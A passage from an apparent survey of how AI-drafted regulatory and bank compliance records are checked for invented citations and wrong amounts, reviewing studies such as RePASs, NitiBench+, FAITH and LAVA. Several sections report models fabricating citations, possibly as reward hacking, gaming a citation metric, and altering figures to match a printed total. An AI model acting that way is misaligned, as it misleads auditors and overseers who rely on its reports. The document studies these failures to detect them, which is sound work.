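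With Qwen3.6-35B, writing claims under individual rules raised citation precision from 57.0% to 68.0% and lowered recall from 56.3% to 53.6%. Ju and Lee consider this a good tradeoff because they regard a false citation as more dangerous than a missing one. However, a model could still write a claim under a rule that does not support it, such as "requires a report" under the identifier for TM-4.

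RefWalk's citation F1 also depended on the level of detail, falling from 54.9% when the program required only the right article to 38.1% when it required the exact paragraph or item wherever the reference answer gave one. The stricter score is probably closer to what an auditor needs for a long article with several exceptions.

The reference answers also have flaws. Four practitioners reviewed 60 questions, and for 20% of them at least two reviewers thought the list of required rules included unnecessary ones. No two reviewers agreed that a rule was missing from any list. A system that correctly omitted an unnecessary rule would therefore lose recall.

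### Covering obligations without contradicting them

An answer can cite the right articles and still leave out what they require. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called RePASs to measure this and used it with ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions about the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre in the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages in the rules. Experts at the centre reviewed 991 of the questions and judged that 87% of the passages linked to them were relevant.

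RePASs uses small language models to compare the answer with the source passages sentence by sentence. It has three components:

- **Entailment:** for each sentence in the answer, a model estimates the probability that a source sentence implies it. The program takes the highest probability for each sentence and averages the results.
- **Contradiction:** the program does the same for the probability that a source sentence conflicts with the answer.
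- **Obligation coverage:** a classifier picks out the source sentences that impose a duty. The program counts a duty as covered if a model gives a probability above 0.7 that some sentence in the answer implies it.

The final score is (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) ÷ 3. If the models worked perfectly, "TM-4 requires a report" would score zero for coverage because it omits the duty to review. But an irrelevant answer that contradicts nothing can still receive 0.33 out of 1, because that is the score when all three components are zero.

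Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, showed how easily a system can exploit the score. They used the same obligation classifier as the score to find sentences stating duties in the retrieved passages, then joined those sentences to form the answer. This scored 0.947, above the 0.859 listed for human experts, even though the result might not answer the question directly. Their best system for writing readable answers scored 0.639.

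In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness. They asked the model Qwen2.5-7B to answer ObliQA questions with and without the retrieved passages. Without the passages, its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations, but their score hardly changed.

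| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Copied obligations | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |

The two Qwen rows use a different selection of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the others. They also differ slightly from each other in size, with 150 questions in the test with passages and 132 in the test without. The components explain the small gap between them. Without passages, the model covered far fewer obligations, but its vague answers also contained less for the passages to contradict, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

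The experts' contradiction score of 0.260 is another reason for caution, because it is higher than the score for copied text and more than three times the score for Qwen's ungrounded answers. Experts are unlikely to have contradicted the rules that often, so the model that detects contradictions probably labels some correct paraphrases as contradictions. Deußer and colleagues recommend publishing RePASs results alongside a test without passages. Even then, a bank would need to check the citations separately, because none of the three components depends on whether the answer cites a rule.

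## How often do models invent or misstate their sources?

Published rates of invented citations range from almost zero to 98%. The rates differ partly because the models tested date from 2023 to late 2026, but also because the studies count different things. A draft with one invented citation out of ten has an error rate of 10% if the study counts citations and 100% if it counts drafts. Some studies count only sources that do not exist, while others also count real sources whose content is misrepresented.

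### Law and regulation

In mid-2026 the German company regenold ran a contest on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Experts wrote or edited 110 questions and, for 98 of them, listed the articles or annexes that a good answer should cite. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports results for five specialist assistants and three general systems.

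| System | Expected articles cited | Expected paragraphs cited | Answers that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 99.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Ansvar AI | 98.8% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts | 98.5% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 93.9% | 89.1% |
| Antifragile AI | 92.4% | 70.8% | 81.2% |
| Anonymous university lab | 87.5% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
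| Unnamed search model from early 2025 | 83.0% | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| Anonymous company | 81.0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Every system found the right article more often than the right paragraph, and the gap was large for half of them. Specialist products did not reliably beat a general model with access to the text.

Some of the misses are debatable. One question was whether the maker of an industrial robot had to enter it in the EU database of high-risk systems. The answer key listed Article 71(1), which sets up the database, but Pharos Labs cited Article 49(1). A lawyer might well prefer Article 49(1), because it contains the duty to register.

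In a second round, each question came at the end of a long conversation. A simulated user then warned that the answer might contain hallucinations and invited the system to think again. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 82.3% of the expected paragraphs, down from 89.7% in the first round. This drop amounts to about seven questions, so some of it could be chance. With retrieved excerpts, the rate hardly changed, from 90.5% to 90.3%.

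The contest does not measure how often systems invent articles. It scores how sparingly each system cites, but an unexpected reference lowers that score whether or not it is real. GPT-5.5 with web search scored 52.3%, about what a system would get if it added one unexpected reference for each expected one.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) provides a more direct count of false references. For the study, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to 21 essay questions. These models are now old; the newest, o3, dates from April 2025. A law graduate checked every mention of a law or court precedent and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were false. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it misquoted one, so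 the rates combine invention with misstatement.

Each model answered under three conditions. The table gives the share of false mentions for laws and precedents together.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statute text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Adding the statute text lowered the rate for every model, but by very different amounts. For GPT-4o, the number of false mentions rose from 16 to 17, and the rate fell only because the model cited more sources overall. The statute text gave the models no direct help with precedents. The study's overall rates depend heavily on o3, which produced 60% of all mentions and 80% of the false ones.

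The best-known hallucination rates for commercial legal research tools are more than two years old. Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters over 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported one. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

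All three products used retrieval, and many of their errors involved real sources. Westlaw's tool cited the US Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. It also had the highest hallucination rate and the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong, which raises any rate counted per answer. The rates record how earlier versions performed and are weak evidence about the versions lawyers use today.

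Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models pointed to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The researchers did not count as errors real cases cited for claims they don't support, so the full error rates must be higher.

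The strongest models of late 2026 do much better, at least on Thai statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited one nonexistent section out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon cited one out of 3,692. The rate of nonexistent citations was 0.2% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, but 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash, so a recent model can still invent many citations.

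These rates may make the models look slightly more accurate than they are. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code numbers its sections in one sequence past 1,700, so a guessed number will usually match a real section, whereas a made-up case name or paper title almost never matches a real one. The section may still be the wrong one. The best model in the test scored 7.78 out of 10 under the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam, even when it could search the statutes.

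### Academic and medical references

Academic references are a useful comparison because researchers can look them up in large public indexes. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web access. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B.

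The average covers models from March 2023 to May 2026, including some very small ones. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. All five came out before the models with the lowest rates in the Thai test, so 35.3% is probably too high for the best current models. The passages may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, so there was no original paper to recall.

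Models got details wrong for many of the real papers they named. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, so a checker that looked up only titles would have given them similar scores. But Opus got the authors right for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%.

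A larger audit from March 2026 shows how much the matching rule can matter. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 references that ten models produced from memory in four academic fields. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, cheap versions. The share of references without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

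To confirm a reference, Naser's program required a match score of at least 80 out of 100, based on title, authors and year. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 22.8%, and the rate across all ten models from 42% to 17%. A model with web access examined 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them genuine. The lower figures are therefore probably closer to the true rate of invention, because the higher ones include many real papers that the models cited inaccurately.

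### What search fixes and what it leaves

Letting the model look up sources removed most of the nonexistent citations in the experiment by Torres and colleagues. Results are more mixed on the open web, because a model with a search tool can still write a web address it never visited.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web addresses that ten systems gave when answering 100 research questions. The systems used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses did not load, depending on the system. Some of these had once worked, so the researchers counted an address as invented only if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By that definition, the systems invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their addresses.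 This count would also include dead links to real pages that the archive never saved.

Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that did a simpler search. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only two agents, and Google's produced most of the addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect either system.

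Invented web addresses were easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its addresses were still dead after correction.

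Citation support means that the cited passage says what the sentence citing it claims, and a working link doesn't guarantee it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) measured citation support for 14 models with web search. A model grader (a language model that scores another model's output) compared each sentence with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the sentences had factual support on the page. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its cited pages were relevant, but its support rate was 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%.

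The scoring was strict, and the grader failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, did not mention the fact or left the matter uncertain. If a passage had one citation at the end, the program also applied it to every earlier uncited sentence. The citation may have been intended only for the last sentence, in which case the program would count errors that a human reader would not.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Either way, adding documents to a bank's evidence bundle may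 not make the citations more accurate.

It is hard to say exactly how often citations are supported, because the measured rate depends on the checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran several automatic checkers on the same AI-written research summaries. The most lenient flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, while strict ones flagged 14% to 18%. Much of the increase came from false alarms, since the strict checkers accepted only about a quarter of the claims known to be supported. A support rate from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for a system checked with a different tool.

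### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the main rates side by side. All of them are error rates, so lower is better.

| Task | Models | Where the citations came from | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai court questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Memory | Statute section does not exist | 0.02% of citations |
| Thai court questions | GLM 5.3 Flash | Memory | Statute section does not exist | 14.9% of citations |
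| US legal documents | GPT-5.1 | Drafting request alone | Case does not exist or has another name | 6.57% of citations |
| Japanese bar exam | Three models from 2024 and 2025 | Memory, with statute text in a third of answers | Source does not exist or is misquoted | 14.8% for laws, 66.9% for precedents |
| US legal research | Three commercial products as of 2024 | Retrieval | False statement or misused source | 17% to 33% of answers |
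| Biomedical references | Five models from 2026 | Memory | Paper not found | 35.3% of responses |
| Academic references | Ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Memory | No confirmed match | 11.4% to 56.8% of citations |
| Web research | Ten systems from 2024 and 2025 | Web search | Address probably never existed | 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses |
| Web research | 11 commercial models from 2025 and 2026 | Web search | Page does not support the sentence | 23% to 61% of cited sentences |

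Newer models usually do better, but not always. Exceptions include the rise that Liu and colleagues found between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and Naser's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 had more unmatched references than Claude Haiku 3.5. Larger size seems to help more consistently. When the biomedical test included several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest named the fewest real papers.

The rate also depends on how well known the source is. The models Naser tested had a rate of 26.6% in language processing and AI, a field whose papers are widely available online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where many are behind paywalls. In the part of the test that compared recent papers with foundational ones, the rates were 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones. Recent papers appear in less of the training text, or in none of it. A bank's internal policies are the extreme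 case, so a bank can't use even the near-zero rates for Thai statutes to predict how a model would cite those policies from memory.

Asking a model for citations can raise the rate of fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from 2024, without giving them any sources. Nine of the versions had received post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When asked a plain question, these nine gave at least one fabricated citation in 34% of their answers. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74%.

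Longer answers do not explain the whole difference, since a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning citations produced a rate of 45%. The number of citations explains some of it, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. The size of the effect also depends on the checking procedure. Naboulsi corrected the planned procedure after finding that it had accepted some fabricated citations as real. Under the original procedure, the rate rose from 32% to 57%.

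For the three versions without post-training, the rate fell instead, from 9% to under 1%, though they rarely cited anything. One possible explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, because the people or programs rating them do not check the sources. Naboulsi tested a simple program that scored answers only on the surface features of their citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. However, the models may instead have been following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi accepts that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it did not change the rewards during training.

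For regulated records, the practical concern is a template that requires citations even when the evidence is missing, as happened with the model-only system that Torres and colleagues tested. Naboulsi's results suggest that such a template encourages a model to invent citations when it has nothing suitable to cite. Those results come from older models working from memory, so the effect could be much smaller for a current model with a complete evidence bundle.

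In Naboulsi's tests, models cited sources less often when the prompt told them that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Only 32% of answers to that prompt cited anything, compared with about 67% for both the plain prompt and the one that asked for citations.

A model can also lower its fabrication rate across all responses by declining to give references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the biomedical test, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Opus therefore looks slightly better than Sonnet across all responses, but clearly worse when only the references given are counted. Topaz and colleagues did not test every model on the same number of passages, so this comparison is only approximate.

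The 2024 hallucination rates for legal research tools also depend on whether incomplete answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on roughly one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, mostly because it could search only articles by its own lawyers, not the wider body of law. Close to half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

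## How are wrong amounts, totals and thresholds detected?

A sentence can cite the right document and still get the number wrong. In the faulty draft about the restaurant owner, citing T1 to T5 would not have corrected the total of $54,700. Numbers are easier to check than the meaning of a rule because a program can recalculate them, but each type of error needs its own check. The examples below use the invented bank alert.

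| Error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied value | "T2 is a deposit of $9,800" | Compare the number with the amount in T2 |
| Wrong scale or unit | "Cash deposits of $47.5 million" | Convert both figures to dollars, then compare |
| Wrong arithmetic | "The five deposits total $54,700" | Add up T1 to T5 |
| Wrongly quoted threshold | "TM-4 applies to four or more deposits within 7 days" | Compare the numbers with the version in force |
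| Wrong comparison with a correct threshold | "T3 exceeds the $10,000 reporting threshold" | Repeat the comparison |
| Value that changes between runs | $47,500 in one draft, $54,700 in the next | Generate several drafts and compare them |

A program that only searched the bundle for each number would miss several of these errors. It would accept $9,800 for T2 because that amount appears in T3. It would also accept the false comparison, since T3 and the threshold are both quoted correctly. A checker therefore has to identify what each number is supposed to describe. One way is to split the text into single claims and check them one at a time, as *FinGround* (2026) does for answers about finance.

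### Right digits, wrong meaning

*Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on the filings of US companies, using quotations from the filings as evidence that a program could check. The models gave 944 confident but wrong answers. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% concerned the wrong item. The program could not detect the first two types, which made up 87% of the wrong answers, because the quotation was genuine and contained the reported digits.

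The models got 79.2% of figures right when the figures came from the current period's financial statements, but only 41.4% when the figures appeared in running text. SAR narratives and account notes are also running text, so a test that uses only tables may overstate how well a model would read a bank's files.

Some numbers go wrong before they reach the model. Many records start as scans or PDFs, which software has to convert into text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples of errors at this step. In one, the software gave a skill a score of 90 instead of 92 because it copied the score from the neighbouring label. In another, an extra digit made a timeout setting ten times too long. If text like this goes into the evidence bundle, a draft that repeats the wrong number will agree with its evidence, and only a comparison with the original page will reveal the mistake.

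### Recovering hidden numbers from company reports

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately models read and calculate from tables. It blanks out numbers in sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large US companies, such as the percentage by which revenue grew. The model receives the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences and has to fill in the missing number. The company's own number serves as the correct answer, so nobody had to write an answer key.

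The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four kinds of reasoning:

- **Direct lookup:** the model copies one cell from a table.
- **Comparative calculation:** it compares one measure across periods or categories, such as revenue in two different years.
- **Bivariate calculation:** it combines two measures, such as profit and revenue to get a profit margin.
- **Multivariate calculation:** it uses three or more measures or a series of calculations.

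Adding up five cash deposits would probably count as multivariate because it takes several steps. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 16 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Kind of reasoning | Hidden numbers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 1,606 | 97.0% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Comparative | 635 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
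| Bivariate | 135 | 94.1% | 96.3% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Multivariate | 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| All | 2,406 | 95.6% | 91.9% | 89.2% | 37.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become less reliable as the reasoning gets more complex, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each multivariate score is based on only ten numbers, so one answer changes it by ten percentage points, and Gemini and Llama both did better on bivariate calculations than on direct lookup. Claude Sonnet 4's column also contains an error. Its scores for the four kinds of reasoning imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, not the reported 95.6%. The comparative score is most likely the wrong one, because the other published figures for this model are consistent with 95.6%.

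The choice of numbers also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a reader could work it out from the material provided. In a pilot study, this rule would have discarded 24 of the 300 numbers that human experts considered recoverable, probably including some of the harder ones. It would also have kept 11 numbers that the experts considered unrecoverable, or 3.8% of those that passed. Claude Sonnet 4's overall error rate on the main test was 4.4%, so a large part of it could come from gaps that have no clear answer.

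One of the most common errors was a wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this error alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%, so about a third of its wrong answers had the right digits. *Show Your Work* had similar results with newer but smaller models. A program can catch many such errors by reading the scale from the table's heading and converting every figure to the same unit.

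Other errors came from using the wrong inputs. In one report, a fund had bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount, and the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. The multiplication is correct but ignores the mortgage. A table elsewhere listed an 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was about $39.8 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used this information, and it gave the published figure of $20.2 million.

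Even that answer matched the published figure only because Gemini shortened the mortgage to $39.7 million before subtracting it from the price. Without this step, the result is $20.1 million, which does not match the published figure to the nearest $0.1 million. A checker has to decide how much difference to allow, which can matter a great deal for a regulated record.

### When $9,500 equals $10,000

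Zhang and colleagues did not want to penalise a model for writing a correct number in a different form. Their program first converts the two numbers being compared to the same scale. It then takes the place value of each number's last non-zero digit as its precision, which is $100 for $9,500 and $10,000 for $10,000. Finally, it rounds both numbers to the coarser precision and checks whether they match. In this example they do, because $9,500 rounds to $10,000.

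| Numbers compared | Precision of each | After rounding | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,230 million and $1.23 billion | $10 million and $10 million | $1.23 billion and $1.23 billion | Yes |
| $9,500 and $10,000 | $100 and $10,000 | $10,000 and $10,000 | Yes |
| $47,500 and $54,700 | $100 and $100 | $47,500 and $54,700 | No |
| $47,500 and $50,000 | $100 and $10,000 | $50,000 and $50,000 | Yes |
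| $54,700 and $50,000 | $100 and $10,000 | $50,000 and $50,000 | Yes |

The rule works well for $1.23 billion and would catch the draft's wrong total. But it treats $9,500 as equal to $10,000, and the difference between them is central to identifying structuring. All five deposits in the invented alert would match $10,000, so a draft that listed each one as $10,000 would pass. The rule would also accept $10,000 in place of $8,000, the lower limit in policy TM-4. A total rounded to $50,000 would match both the true total and the wrong one.

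This tolerance is reasonable for company reports, because a sentence often rounds a figure that a table gives in full. A bank should instead compare transaction amounts to the cent and allow rounding only where the draft marks a figure as approximate.

The text describes the rule as rounding to the coarser precision. The printed algorithm calculates that precision, but its next line divides instead by an undefined quantity labelled as the minimum precision. If that means the finer of the two, $9,500 and $10,000 would no longer match, but neither would $1.2 billion and $1,230 million. The first version that Zhang and colleagues published has the same mismatch. The printed line is probably a slip, because their project page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark* (2025), also describes the coarser precision. Anyone who reuses the rule should still test the code with a few pairs of numbers near a threshold.

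The program checks units such as dollars or percentages separately. An answer fails if it leaves out a unit that the original contains, so "20.2 million" would not match "$20.2 million". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value for 97.8% of the hidden numbers but the right unit for only 93.1%. Nearly three-quarters of its errors involved only the unit. Some of those could be harmless omissions that a bank working in one currency might reasonably ignore.

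### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

A model can avoid many calculation errors by writing the formula and letting ordinary software calculate the result, a method called delegated arithmetic. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAVA*, tested such a system on about 1,000 scanned or digital documents at the Canadian bank BMO. LAVA checks the documents in mortgage applications, such as payslips, bank statements and tax forms, against rules written by the bank's staff.

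When a rule involves a calculation, LAVA proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the document and writes a formula, without working out the answer.
2. A program calculates the result.
3. A second model call checks whether the formula fits the rule.
4. If it does not, the model writes a new formula with the rejected one as a negative example. The test allowed up to two retries.

The study reports two error rates. The factual hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain evidence not found in the document or use the wrong formula. The numerical infidelity rate is the share of responses that reach a wrong numerical result or a conclusion that conflicts with the numbers.

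Shu and colleagues illustrate factual hallucination and numerical infidelity with a payslip. It lists deductions of 1,427.28, 4,683.88, 344.28, 660.50 and 617.50, which add up to 7,733.44, but gives their total as 7,633.44. A correct response reports the difference of 100. In the factual hallucination, the model changes 660.50 to 560.50, so the sum matches the printed total. In the numerical infidelity, it lists all five deductions correctly but still gives their sum as 7,633.44. Both responses approve a payslip that should fail the check, and in both the model seems to have adjusted its figures to match the printed total.

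The table compares LAVA with the best of three simpler systems, which gave the same model cleaned-up text from the documents. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

| Type of rule | Factual hallucination, simpler system | Factual hallucination, LAVA | Numerical infidelity, simpler system | Numerical infidelity, LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
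| Conditional logic | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Multi-step logic | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unconstrained arithmetic | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Constrained arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Constrained arithmetic means a calculation with extra instructions, such as rounding to two decimal places or using a printed subtotal instead of adding up the items. LAVA made almost no numerical errors in either arithmetic category, but it used wrong evidence or a wrong formula in 3% to 5% of responses, and a calculator doesn't catch those mistakes.

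Shu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how often responses did not exactly match the correct answer. Without the arithmetic module, the failure rate on constrained arithmetic rose from 0.07 to 0.56. This is strong evidence that the module as a whole helps, but it does not show how much the calculator contributed, because removing the module also removed the second model's check and the retries.

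Calculation errors probably explain only part of the increase. On unconstrained arithmetic, failures rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and the simpler system in the table made numerical errors in 10% of its responses on constrained arithmetic. Many of the extra failures may have come from ignored instructions, such as the one to leave the formula empty when the payslip gives no hours.

Reading the document correctly mattered about as much as the calculation. LAVA normally converts each page into text with markup that preserves its tables and groups of fields. When Shu and colleagues replaced this with plain text but kept the calculator, failures on constrained arithmetic rose to 0.48. A model that matches amounts to the wrong labels will put the wrong numbers into its formula.

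### Recalculating the draft's total

For the invented alert, a LAVA-style model would write 9,500 + 9,200 + 9,800 + 9,400 + 9,600, and the calculator would return 47,500. This recalculation proves that the draft's total is off by $7,200. Bookkeepers treat a difference that is a multiple of nine, as this one is, as a sign of swapped digits, because reordering a number's digits always changes it by a multiple of nine. This would help a reviewer explain the error.

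The model could still type one of the five amounts incorrectly. In a safer design, the model would write T1 + T2 + T3 + T4 + T5 and the program would take the amounts from the bundle. The program could then reject an invented deposit because it would have no identifier.

The model might also add up the wrong transactions. Leaving out T5 gives $37,900, and including the outgoing wire, T6, gives $92,500. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but neither sum is the total of the cash deposits. To catch this, the program needs its own definition of the total, such as "all incoming cash between 3 and 12 March". Hall and colleagues' checker for company accounts works this way.

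### Checking a threshold and the comparison

A wrongly quoted threshold is fairly easy to catch if the rule is in the bundle. The checker extracts the numbers from the draft's description of TM-4 and compares them with version 3, which requires three deposits within 14 days. Checking only that the numbers appear in the bundle could miss an error, because the bundle also contains the old version's four deposits and 7 days.

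A draft can correctly compare two accurate numbers and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose it reads, "The deposits total $47,500, which exceeds $10,000, so the bank must file a currency transaction report." The conclusion is false because the threshold applies to one business day, and the highest daily total in the alert is $9,800.

To test such a statement, a program needs the amount, the threshold, the period over which to add up transactions and the exact comparison, such as "more than" or "at least". The federal rule applies to amounts of more than $10,000, so a single deposit of exactly $10,000 does not require a report. TM-4 applies to three or more deposits, so exactly three are enough. Confusing the two comparisons would change the outcome in either case, and a search for matching numbers would not detect the error.

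LAVA leaves many comparisons of this kind to the language model. For example, if a payslip shows an employment insurance contribution for the year to date but none for the current period, one rule requires that the year-to-date amount not exceed the official cap. Shu and colleagues class this rule as conditional logic, and LAVA sends it to the model instead of the calculator.

Results for such rules are good overall, but simpler systems struggled with unusual cases, such as missing values and amounts at a boundary. On conditional rules, the three simpler systems gave the wrong verdict in 23% to 27% of these cases, compared with 2% for LAVA. The arithmetic module cannot explain this difference, since removing it left the failure rate for conditional rules unchanged at 0.03. Replacing the structured version with plain text raised the rate to 0.63.

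Comparing values in code is more dependable than asking a second language model to look for contradictions. *SEC-FinTables* (2026) found that current models were only partly competent at detecting logical inconsistencies in financial tables, and *FinVerBench* (2026) tests a similar skill with errors planted in financial statements. A bank's thresholds are few and well defined, so it can write most of the comparisons as rules in code, which people would then need to keep up to date.

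### Amounts that come from training

The checks so far are designed for models that use the evidence, even if they use it incorrectly. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied models that often wrote amounts unrelated to the evidence. Organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from a particular field, to make drafts sound more professional or follow a house style.

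Li and Liu fine-tuned one version of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing. They fine-tuned another on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 arithmetic exercises. Each model then summarised 240 short financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. Li and Liu sorted invented numerical claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect.

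| Level | Example | How the program looks for it | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Currency sign or code with a number | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Large number without a currency, compared with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | Phrases that imply a trend or state, compared with the source | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

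(The study's abstract gives 98% as the highest overt rate, but its results tables give 90.8%.)

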